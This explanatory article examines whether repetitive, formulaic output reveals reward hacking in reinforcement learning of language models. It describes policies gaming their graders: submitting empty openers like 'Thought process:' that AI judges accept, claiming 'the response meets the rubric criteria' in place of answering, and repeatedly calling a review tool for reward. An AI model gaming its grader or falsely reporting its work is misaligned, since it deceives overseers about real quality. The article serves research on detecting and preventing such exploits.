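# Formulaic outputs as a sign of reward exploitation in reinforcement learning

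## What are mode collapse and reward exploitation, and why might one reveal the other?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its outputs and updating it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reward exploitation, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, occurs when the model earns reward through errors in the scoring without doing the intended task any better. Mode collapse occurs when the model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many forms it could produce. Both can happen during reinforcement learning, sometimes together. Repetition is much easier to spot than a scoring error, so it could serve as a sign of reward exploitation, but its reliability depends on what else makes a model repeat itself.

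### One step of training

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a competition problem as a test case. The task is to count the pairs of integers (x, y), both between −100 and 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117.

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because for every prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. A training step begins by sampling outputs, called rollouts, from that distribution, say eight for one prompt. A grader then assigns each rollout a reward. Suppose it gives 1 to rollouts that end in the reference answer, 117, and 0 to all others, and two of the eight end in 117. The update changes the policy's parameters to make those two rollouts a little more probable and the other six a little less. The process repeats with new batches of prompts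 for hundreds of steps or more.

One widely used method for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same value, so the update reinforces the whole text of a correct rollout, including any opening phrase or layout that happened to accompany the right answer. Because a rollout's value depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group, GRPO often uses many samples per prompt, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement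 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The DeepSeek team drew 64.

Many recipes add a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between policy and reference, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Clay and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty, that it keeps the language fluent and that it is supposed to prevent reward exploitation.

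Reinforcement learning of this kind mostly shifts probability among outputs the model could already produce. When Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation, a model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so after about 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned it. Rewards for partial progress can get around this limit. The same limit should apply to exploits, because training cannot reinforce one that the policy never samples.

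### When the grader is wrong

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), sorts graders by where the reward comes from. A learned reward model is a network trained on human choices between pairs of answers. An AI judge is a language model prompted to evaluate answers. A verifier is a program that, for example, compares the final answer with an answer key or runs tests on the model's code. Each approximates a fuller standard that nobody can compute, and each leaves part of it out. A reward model reduces many people's preferences to one number, an AI judge has its own blind spots, and a verifier that checks the final answer doesn't check how the model reached it.

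In the survey's notation, r\*(x, y) is the true objective for a prompt x and an output y, and r̃(x, y) is the grader's score. The survey defines exploitation as training that moves probability towards outputs that raise r̃ while lowering r\*. A slightly wider definition is more useful for diagnosis. Under it, exploitation occurs when the score rises because of the grader's error while real quality stays the same or falls. Exploitation is a case of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

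The KL penalty does not prevent reward exploitation, because it measures how far the policy has moved but not whether the move improved its outputs. A policy can therefore pick up a well-rewarded habit, such as a flattering tone, and incur only a small penalty.

A real case resembles the eight-rollout example. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt, no KL penalty and an AI judge as the only source of reward. The judge compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. Some judges accept a reply that is only "{" or "Thought process:"; one judge accepted these strings on 63% and 61% of 471 problems, respectively. Suppose all eight rollouts fail to solve a hard problem, but one of them is just "Thought process:" and the judge accepts it. The average reward is 0.125, and that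 reply gets a value of about +2.65, more than a correct answer got in the earlier example.

The policy came to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. Lyu and colleagues detected this by checking the outputs against a gold grader, a more trusted measure of quality that is not used in training. The untouched model produced the exploiting strings in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers first planted them in its fine-tuning data. Control runs without planted strings showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

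### Where the term "mode collapse" comes from

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into outputs such as images, and a discriminator estimates whether each output came from the real data or from the generator. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. It also warns of "the Helvetica scenario", now usually called mode collapse, in which the generator turns too many different random inputs into the same output. This can happen if the generator is trained for too long without updating the discriminator.

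Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains why. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by mapping every input to the single point that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Complete collapse is rare in practice, but partial collapse is common, and the generator may produce many images with the same colours and textures, or several views of one dog. In a toy demonstration, the generator cycles through kinds of sample, moving to another each time the discriminator learns to reject the current one.

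This resembles a policy settling on whatever its grader scores highly, and the resemblance has a formal basis. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) showed that adversarial training can be rewritten as a modified form of reinforcement learning in which the generator acts and the discriminator evaluates.

The analogy has two limits. First, a discriminator keeps learning, whereas a language model's grader often stays fixed for the whole run, in which case nothing pushes the policy away from a bad solution once it has settled on one. Second, and more importantly, an adversarial network is meant to reproduce the distribution of the real data, so a generator that covers only part of it has failed. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such target. Pfau and Vinyals themselves point out that the optimal policy is deterministic when the policy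 can observe everything relevant. A language model that gives one excellent answer to each prompt, word for word, every time, may have done exactly what it was trained to do, so collapse is not necessarily a fault there, as it is in an adversarial network.

Whether a model's answers are too repetitive depends on what they are compared with. One can choose as the target a population that the model ought to resemble. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares the average similarity between two of a model's answers to the same prompt with the average similarity between two answers from such a population. On a set of programming problems, four models initially had between 0.74 and 1.64 times the similarity found among human solutions, so some were more varied than people.

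### Three things people call sameness

Writers use "mode collapse" for at least three patterns, and a policy can show any of them without the others.

A policy shows sameness within a prompt when its repeated samples for that prompt resemble each other. For example, all eight rollouts for the integer-pair problem might factor the equation the same way and end in 117.

Sameness across prompts means that answers to different questions resemble each other. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that act over several turns, describes a form of this called template collapse. The model's reasoning varies from sample to sample, so it looks healthy for any single prompt, but it hardly depends on the prompt. Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, misses this when computed prompt by prompt. Mutual information, which measures how much an output reveals about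 its prompt, is meant to catch it. The reverse also occurs when a policy gives a nearly fixed answer to each prompt but fits every answer closely to its question.

A stylistic habit is a tic that recurs even when the content varies. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, gives "ChatGPTese" and "the Midjourney look" as examples, along with chatbots that steer poems towards rhyme when the user wanted none. Any one of these outputs can look polished. The page suggests that the problem persists partly because the loss of variety shows only across a large collection.

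A trick like "Thought process:" would be easiest to spot by comparing responses to different prompts, because it does not depend on the question. Eight matching solutions to one mathematics problem are much weaker evidence of reward exploitation.

### The conjecture and its rivals

Formulaic output could be a warning sign of reward exploitation, on the conjecture that a model will keep repeating a trick that works on every prompt. A real answer has to change with the question, but a trick that always satisfies a faulty grader can stay the same, and training will reinforce it on every prompt where it turns up.

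Some published cases fit this pattern. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a policy was trained with GRPO against a grader that penalises wrong steps in a solution. It ended up producing only the line "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", which contains no mathematics and therefore no mistakes. In *Learning to Present* (2026), an agent for making slides ended up calling a single review tool over and over, because the tool reported success each time without changing anything.

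*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) was early in treating mode collapse as a symptom of reward exploitation, and it measured exploitation by the similarity between a model's completions. This measure is convenient, but it assumes that similar outputs come from exploitation, so it cannot be used to test whether they have another cause.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classes reward exploitation and mode collapse as separate failures that look alike on the usual training dashboard, because in both the reward goes up and the KL figure stays unremarkable. To detect exploitation, developers need a gold grader, such as a fresh round of human judgements, and they often skip that step or leave it until the end of training. To detect collapse, they only need to measure the variety of the outputs, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. If that measure could also reliably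 detect exploitation, developers could check for exploitation at every training step.

Exploitation, however, is only one of three explanations for a formulaic output.

Benign convergence occurs when outputs become more alike by settling on a correct or harmless form, with no grader error involved. Most mathematics problems have one right answer, so a policy's answers will match more often as it improves. Wang, Gui and colleagues accept that falling entropy may simply reflect a model becoming more specialised and confident. Outputs can also converge on one of several good forms, even with a flawless grader. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that when several answers earn the same reward, putting all the probability on one of them is still an optimal solution.

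A training artefact is a narrowing of outputs caused by the data, the algorithm or the regularisation, not by a grader's error. It may or may not do harm. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through the same sequence of training stages. One lost 62% of its original diversity in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and the other lost 38%. Both losses occurred before reinforcement learning began, so reward exploitation could not have caused them.

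These explanations can hold at once. A policy may start reinforcement learning with outputs already narrowed by fine-tuning, settle on a sensible layout for its answers, and then also exploit a flaw in its grader. A stock phrase alone is not enough to tell which of these produced it.

Formulaic output is a reliable sign of reward exploitation only if it is common when a policy is exploiting its grader and rare when it is not. The collapsed solution line and the repeated tool call are evidence only about the first condition, since they come from runs in which someone had already found an exploit. Testing the second requires counting how many runs grew repetitive among those where a gold grader showed no exploitation, such as the 24 in which Lyu and colleagues saw none.

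## Why does exploiting a grader make outputs alike?

Training can strengthen a trick only if the policy produces it and the grader accepts it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives the gradient for a prompt x as the sum over possible outputs y of π(y|x) · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x). Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces y, r is the reward, and the last factor is the change in the parameters that makes y more likely. An output with zero probability or zero reward therefore contributes nothing. A probable, highly rewarded output becomes more probable, so it contributes more at the next step. The paper proves that if the reward favours whichever answer the policy samples most often, the policy ends up giving that answer with probability 1, even if it is wrong.

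This explains why outputs for the same prompt become alike. Outputs also become alike across prompts when one trick, such as a "{" that fools the judge, earns reward on many of them, because training on those prompts then pushes the policy toward the same trick.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for AI judges that score answers against a list of criteria. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur from prompt to prompt. A policy can satisfy them by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content, and training reinforces the habit "on every prompt at once". The slide-making agent in *Learning to Present* exploited a similar target, a review tool that gave a reward of 0.01 per call. The agent called it 35 times in 35 turns, which earned 0.35 and produced no slides.

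A shortcut learned on one prompt can also spread to others, because the policy uses the same parameters for all prompts. In one experiment, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model with GRPO on a single example where a bare final answer earned a high reward. By step 58, the average response had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark had fallen from 65% to 48%.

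### Predicting which trick wins

Most graders have several flaws, and it isn't obvious which one a policy will find. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried 13 kinds of empty answer on a range of AI judges. One small judge accepted symbols such as "{" about 24% of the time, yet a policy trained against it never exploited it. The policy did exploit a version of that judge that the researchers had fine-tuned to be more accurate. They suspected their policy was too weak to find the original judge's flaws.

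Lyu and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation. They define a trick's exposure as its propensity multiplied by the judge's false positive rate. Propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of the trick, and the false positive rate is here the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of rollouts per step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. A trick has no exposure if the policy never produces it or the judge always rejects it.

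To test this, they used 14 families of empty answers, none of which attempts the problem. Thirteen came from Huang and colleagues, and include a lone "{", random characters, the word "True", a fake system notice and a bare claim that the answer is correct. The last consists of reasoning openers such as "Thought process:", which *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* had identified as a weakness of AI judges. The researchers measured how often each of seven judges accepted one string from each family across 471 problems.

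The researchers seeded the strings in a fine-tuning set of 2,000 examples, which otherwise held the policy's own correct answers. Each family of strings made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated over three versions of the policy so that every family had each share once. This kept a string's frequency independent of how readily the judges accepted it. Of the 36 main runs, 33 started from these seeded policies and three from unseeded controls. Every run lasted 300 steps of 256 rollouts each. The researchers counted a family as exploited when the percentage of test responses that belonged to it, passed the judge and failed the gold grader rose by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

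In all 12 runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs it led on neither factor. Exposure is also consistent with the result that Huang and colleagues left unexplained. The fine-tuned judge accepts "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepts it on only 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

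The twelve-out-of-twelve result is weaker evidence than it seems, because those runs began from only three starting policies. A follow-up with six new starting policies is more convincing. Each policy had only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose pairs for which exposure and one of its factors predicted different winners, and they recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six cases.

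Exposure has a smaller advantage over false positive rate on the broader task of separating the patterns that a policy exploits from those it doesn't. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern outranked a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time by exposure and 93.7% of the time by false positive rate. Auditing the judge alone would therefore considerably narrow the list of patterns likely to be exploited. The research group EleutherAI has also tried to forecast exploits from a model's propensity to produce them, but its method still needs testing in real reinforcement learning runs.

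### The arithmetic of a takeover

Suppose the policy produces a trick in 2% of its rollouts and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. At 256 rollouts per step, the trick's exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about three rewarded exploits per step, which is enough for it to take hold. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. By the trend that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the patterns that did, the onset for an exposure of three is around step 90.

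Each exploited pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before its onset. If a takeover requires a roughly fixed number of rewarded responses, doubling the exposure (rewarded responses per step) should halve the time to onset, and the fitted trend is close to that. A fixed requirement would also explain why no takeover occurred in the unseeded controls. Even if a judge had accepted every empty answer from the original policy, the exposure would have been below 0.03 per step, and collecting 234 rewarded responses would have taken about 8,000 steps.

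GRPO weights each output by its advantage, which depends on the rewards of the other outputs in its group. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, a rewarded output has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of reward on that prompt. The advantage of a rewarded output is therefore larger when reward is rarer on that prompt.

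For a group of eight rollouts, Lyu and colleagues use √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. A lone rewarded rollout gets about 2.5. The earlier figure of 2.65 uses the population standard deviation, which divides by eight instead of seven. If the judge always accepts a trick and rejects everything else, the formula gives the following values as the trick spreads.

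| Rollouts using the trick | Advantage of each | Advantage of each other rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none left |

At first, when few of the eight rollouts in a group use the trick, training strongly reinforces it and only slightly penalizes each failed attempt. Once seven rollouts use it, the strongest pressure is against the one that still tries the problem and fails, so the remaining variety disappears quickly. When all eight use it, every reward is the same, the variance is zero and, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes, the group yields no useful advantage. The reward then pushes the policy neither towards the trick nor away from it.

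GRPO calculates a rollout's advantage from the group's rewards, regardless of how the policy reached its answer. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that the only correct answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87 whether the policy reasoned its way there or guessed.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a more general account of this snowballing by deriving the condition under which wrong answers make up a growing share of the answers a grader accepts. The condition depends on the sum of two terms. The first is never negative and, other things equal, rises with the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because more of the gradient then comes from wrong answers. The second depends on whether the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrong accepted answers over correct ones. If the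 second term is negative and large enough to outweigh the first, the share shrinks. Once some accepted answers are wrong, wrong answers are therefore more likely to become dominant, but this is not guaranteed.

### When one trick replaces another

Exposure predicts which trick takes hold first, but a different one may dominate by the end of the run. Lyu and colleagues saw a second pattern take hold in six runs, including follow-up runs. In one, the policy first exploited "{", which its judge accepts on 69% of problems. Ten steps later, "Thought process:" also took hold. The judge accepts it on 86% of problems, and by step 300 it had replaced "{".

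The later pattern had the higher false positive rate in all six cases, and the group calculation explains why. A trick becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average rollout in its group. Early in training that average is low, so the trick that collects the most rewards spreads fastest. Once "{" fills most groups, the average approaches 69%, and only a trick with a higher acceptance rate can still spread, provided the policy still samples it. In one run the policy had already stopped producing the better-accepted pattern, so the first pattern to dominate remained dominant.

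Blocking a phrase may not help for long. The researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and the policy still exploited the judge in all four. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that had originally taken hold, and a different one took hold instead, 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. A check for one known phrase would miss the replacement, but a measure of similarity across prompts might catch both patterns.

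### Why hard prompts favour exploits

In the main runs, exploitation took over only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It took over in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. The policy still had room to improve on the easy problems, since it had solved them only five to seven times in eight.

The judges were equally lenient on hard and easy problems, accepting 14.7% of the empty answers in both sets. But early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted only 19% to 23% of all responses to hard problems, compared with 61% to 67% of those to easy ones. By the formula above, a rewarded response then has an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a typical hard problem and only 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one.

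Whether training reinforces a trick also depends on how often the judge rejects it. If a judge accepts a trick with probability f and an average response with probability q, the trick's expected advantage is proportional to (f − q)/√(q(1 − q)). For the trick with 60% acceptance, this expression equals +1.0 on hard problems, where q is 20%, and about −0.08 on easy problems, where q is 64%. On easy problems, then, training slightly discourages the trick, and the policy does better by answering the question. This would explain why some patterns on easy problems did not spread despite exposures as high as 9.4.

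The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, which confounds the comparison, and the researchers did not repeat the training on problems from one source. The gap in advantage still persists when they look at a single source.

Lyu and colleagues calculate that subtracting the average is enough to give a rewarded response about twice as large a push on hard problems as on easy ones, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cannot explain all of this. The division may still make things worse. *GARDO* (2025) found that removing it reduced reward exploitation in image generators but did not end it.

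In another setting GRPO's scaling seems to have helped. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that answer questions about images, with a reward of +5 for one exact refusal sentence and −1 or less for most other responses. They introduced this flaw deliberately and kept it the same for every input, and in the worst configurations the outputs collapsed almost entirely into a template. Models trained with GRPO were slower to exploit the reward than those trained with RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others. After training, a judge classed 48% to 53% of responses as exploitation under GRPO and 67% to 68% under RLOO. The researchers attribute this to normalisation diluting extreme rewards. In a group of eight, a lone +5 among seven scores of −1 is 6 points above the others' average, but dividing by the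 standard deviation, as GRPO does, reduces it to 2.5, the same as any other lone success, so the scaling shrinks a very large reward even though it magnifies a rare small one.

Harder tasks can also raise a model's propensity to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing models, without further training, on puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi. The models could cheat by reading a hidden solution file or exploiting a bug in the game's code. For most models and games, the share of attempts that used one of these shortcuts rose with each level of difficulty.

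Some shortcuts, however, get harder as the task does. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found less exploitation on a difficult set of coding problems than on an easier one, and attributes this to the hack being harder to carry out. But writing a fixed string such as "{" takes no more skill on an olympiad problem than on simple addition, so an exploit that ignores the prompt keeps working where honest attempts and exploits that take more skill fail.

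### Does it happen without seeding?

The experiments by Lyu and colleagues used one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and strings that the researchers had seeded. They show that making a trick more frequent can cause it to take over, but not how often policies discover such tricks unaided. Policies sometimes do discover them. A policy with 7 billion parameters and no seeded strings exploited the fine-tuned judge of Huang and colleagues, producing "{" and long stretches of gibberish after about 450 iterations.

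In a broader case, Yang and colleagues trained unseeded policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. They compared scores from the AI judge used in training with scores from a stronger judge, the gold grader. For the largest policy on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

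The researchers then made the target less constant by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. This should slow the convergence of outputs if a fixed flaw causes it, and it did. On scientific questions, the largest policy's gold score late in training averaged 57% with half the criteria dropped and 50% with none dropped. Its entropy was also higher, at 0.347 against 0.295. The entropy result is weaker evidence, because dropping criteria makes the updates noisier and noise alone might keep outputs varied. Together with the seeded runs, though, it is good evidence that exploiting a flaw common to many prompts pushes outputs towards a common form.

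Outputs can share that form without having identical text. One of the 14 families consists of new random characters for each problem, so its answers ignore the question but differ from each other. Lyu and colleagues looked only for known kinds of empty answers, so they could not have detected an exploit that differs from prompt to prompt. Their results show what happens when a policy exploits this type of flaw, but not what proportion of exploits are of this type.

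### Why the argument does not run backwards

The arithmetic doesn't depend on the grader being wrong, so it applies equally to benign convergence. For example, a group of eight correct solutions produces the same zeros as eight successful tricks.

Moya and colleagues prove that if the only information about correctness is the grader's own verdicts, the complete training record, including every prompt, response, reward and gradient, would look the same whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong. Any alarm based on that record alone, including one triggered by repetition, must therefore go off equally often in both cases.

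In practice, people use outside knowledge to judge repeated outputs. Anyone who reads "{" as the answer to a mathematics problem can see that it is not a solution, and that judgement exposes the fault more than the repetition does. A repeated opening sentence or a standard set of headings is harder to judge, because it could accompany good work or replace it. It could also have nothing to do with the grader. Wang, Gui and colleagues found that when rewards barely differ between a prompt's rollouts, regularisation can dominate the updates and push reasoning towards templates that don't depend on the prompt.

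## Which formulaic texts have been traced to a flawed grader?

Tracing a stock phrase to a flawed grader requires testing the grader. The most direct test is to submit the phrase alone and see whether it earns reward. Researchers can also regrade a policy's outputs after closing the suspected loophole, or compare the rewards of outputs with and without the phrase. Few published cases include any of these tests. The others rely on what developers chose to report or on inference from the text.

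### Empty openers that a judge accepted

The best-tested case began by accident, in a training run described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The policy answered questions with known answers, and a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each response matched the reference. When the run collapsed, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy produced openers such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." with no solution after them. The KL divergence also surged, so anyone watching an ordinary training dashboard would have seen that something was wrong in this run.

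The researchers then tested the judge by submitting ten strings as complete answers to more than 18,000 questions from five test sets. The strings were the three openers, "Solution" in three other languages, three punctuation marks and a blank space. The researchers also tested other judges with the same strings, including leading commercial models of the time.

| Judge | Accepts "Thought process:" on the MATH test set | Average over all strings and test sets | Worst single result |
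|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 88.7% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (used in the collapsed run) | 87.8% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| General-Verifier | 55.2% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.8% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10.8% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired judge) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The judge from the collapsed run accepted "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the test set. The policy had converged on phrases that its own grader usually rewarded, so another explanation is unlikely.

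A routine check of this judge would have found little wrong. Its verdicts on 500 ordinary responses closely matched human ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Its instructions were also to reject any solution that was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. The flaw appeared only on answers that no honest solver would give.

Such flaws can be narrow. General-Verifier, a model built for checking answers, accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition but a lone comma on only 0.1%. Training against it would therefore favour that phrase. Paraphrases of a known trick can also work. GPT-4o accepted "mental process" on 16% of school arithmetic problems in one set. Having the judge reason before its verdict and taking a majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help. Together, these measures raised the smaller Qwen judge's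 average acceptance rate on the same arithmetic problems from 13% to 88%.

Two remedies worked better. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, cut the larger Qwen judge's average acceptance rate on MATH from 79% to 3%. The researchers also fine-tuned new judges with 20,000 extra examples, each the first sentence of a model's solution, labelled as wrong. These judges accepted almost none of the ten strings, although none of the strings appeared in the extra examples. This result may explain how the policy came to produce such strings, since its solutions probably already began with similar lines, in which case it only had to stop after the first one.

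Rule-based verifiers tend to make the opposite error, rejecting correct answers written in an unfamiliar form. On VerifyBench, a benchmark of answers with human-checked verdicts, the rule-based program Math-Verify was right 67% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B was right 94% of the time, even though it can wrongly accept empty openers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues, whose fine-tuned judge accepted "{", studied the pitfalls of both kinds of verifier in mathematics. A rule that looks for a number should reject "Solution", but it can still make outputs alike by rewarding only the notation it recognises. Strictly speaking, this is also exploitation, because the policy gains reward by adapting to an error without improving its mathematics, but it does little harm because the rewarded answers are correct.

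### Claims in place of answers

In a case from October 2026, a policy learned to describe an answer instead of giving one. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on science questions, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and the judge marked each one as met or unmet. They first trained one policy with supervised fine-tuning on answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score, then with reinforcement learning using GRPO.

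One prompt was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy responded that it had derived the distribution, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this response full marks. A policy prepared differently wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

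A keyword search found claims of this kind in 75.2% of 4,096 responses from that step. The researchers had the same judge regrade these responses under stricter instructions to give no credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The mean score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404, an average loss of about 0.57 for each flagged response.

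This is strong evidence that the judge had been rewarding empty claims, but the size of the loss is less certain because stricter instructions might lower the scores of honest answers too. The comparison policy's mean score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889, but the search had flagged only 1.7% of its responses, so the regrading affected very few of them. Wang, Shi and colleagues also used an independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, told to ignore such claims. On held-out science questions, it still scored policies higher after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone (0.682 against 0.606 for the smaller of two models). Those scores may come from other checkpoints, but they suggest that reinforcement learning in this set-up can teach something useful as well as the habit of making empty claims.

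The same judge scored both policies, so its flaw alone cannot explain why only one exploited it. Before reinforcement learning, the exploiting policy had learned to reproduce complete answers by the larger model, while the other had written its own answers and learned to match the larger model's next-token probabilities at each point. Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the larger model's answers already contained some claims of compliance, although its instructions forbade any mention of the rubric. The policy would have copied these claims during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning would then have amplified them. This fits the finding by Lyu and colleagues that an exploit requires both a lenient judge and a policy that already produces it occasionally.

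A second run supports this explanation. This time the larger model received the rubric and a request for a complete answer, without the instruction to maximise the score. The policy learned a different trick, writing instructions for an answer. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it produced lines such as "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation on SSDs", and the judge gave the response 30 out of 30. By step 896, 42.6% of responses contained at least five bullet points that began with words like "Discuss" or "Provide". Because that count can include legitimate advice, the researchers regraded the flagged responses and required evidence of the requested content. The mean score fell from 0.677 to 0.362.

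The responses in both runs were formulaic. They named the question's topic and often its technical terms, but the claims or commands around those terms recurred from prompt to prompt. In the first run, the judge gave full marks to all eight responses in 41.2% of the groups at step 600, so the rubric score did not discourage the formula within those groups.

### OpenAI's goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward signal, though the evidence is more indirect than in the two previous cases.

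In November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a prompt telling the model to be playful and acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average non-Nerdy response.

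That concentration did not show that a grader was at fault, because the prompt alone might have led the model to write about goblins. OpenAI therefore compared outputs from reinforcement learning on the same task, checking whether those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" received different rewards from those that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

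Comparing outputs from the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks invite both goblins and high scores. It doesn't isolate the effect of the word, though, because an output that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, which may have raised its score. A more decisive test would replace "goblin" with an ordinary word, leave everything else unchanged and score both versions. The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much extra reward the creature words earned.

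OpenAI concludes that the habit also spread beyond the condition it had rewarded. The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs containing the tic enter the data for later supervised fine-tuning, and the next model produces the tic even more readily. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

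OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often afterward. The drop is weak evidence that the reward caused the habit, because retiring the personality removed the prompt but didn't change the model's training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. For later models, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. If the loop worked as described, GPT-5.5 inherited part of the habit through training data from an earlier model that had exploited a reward.

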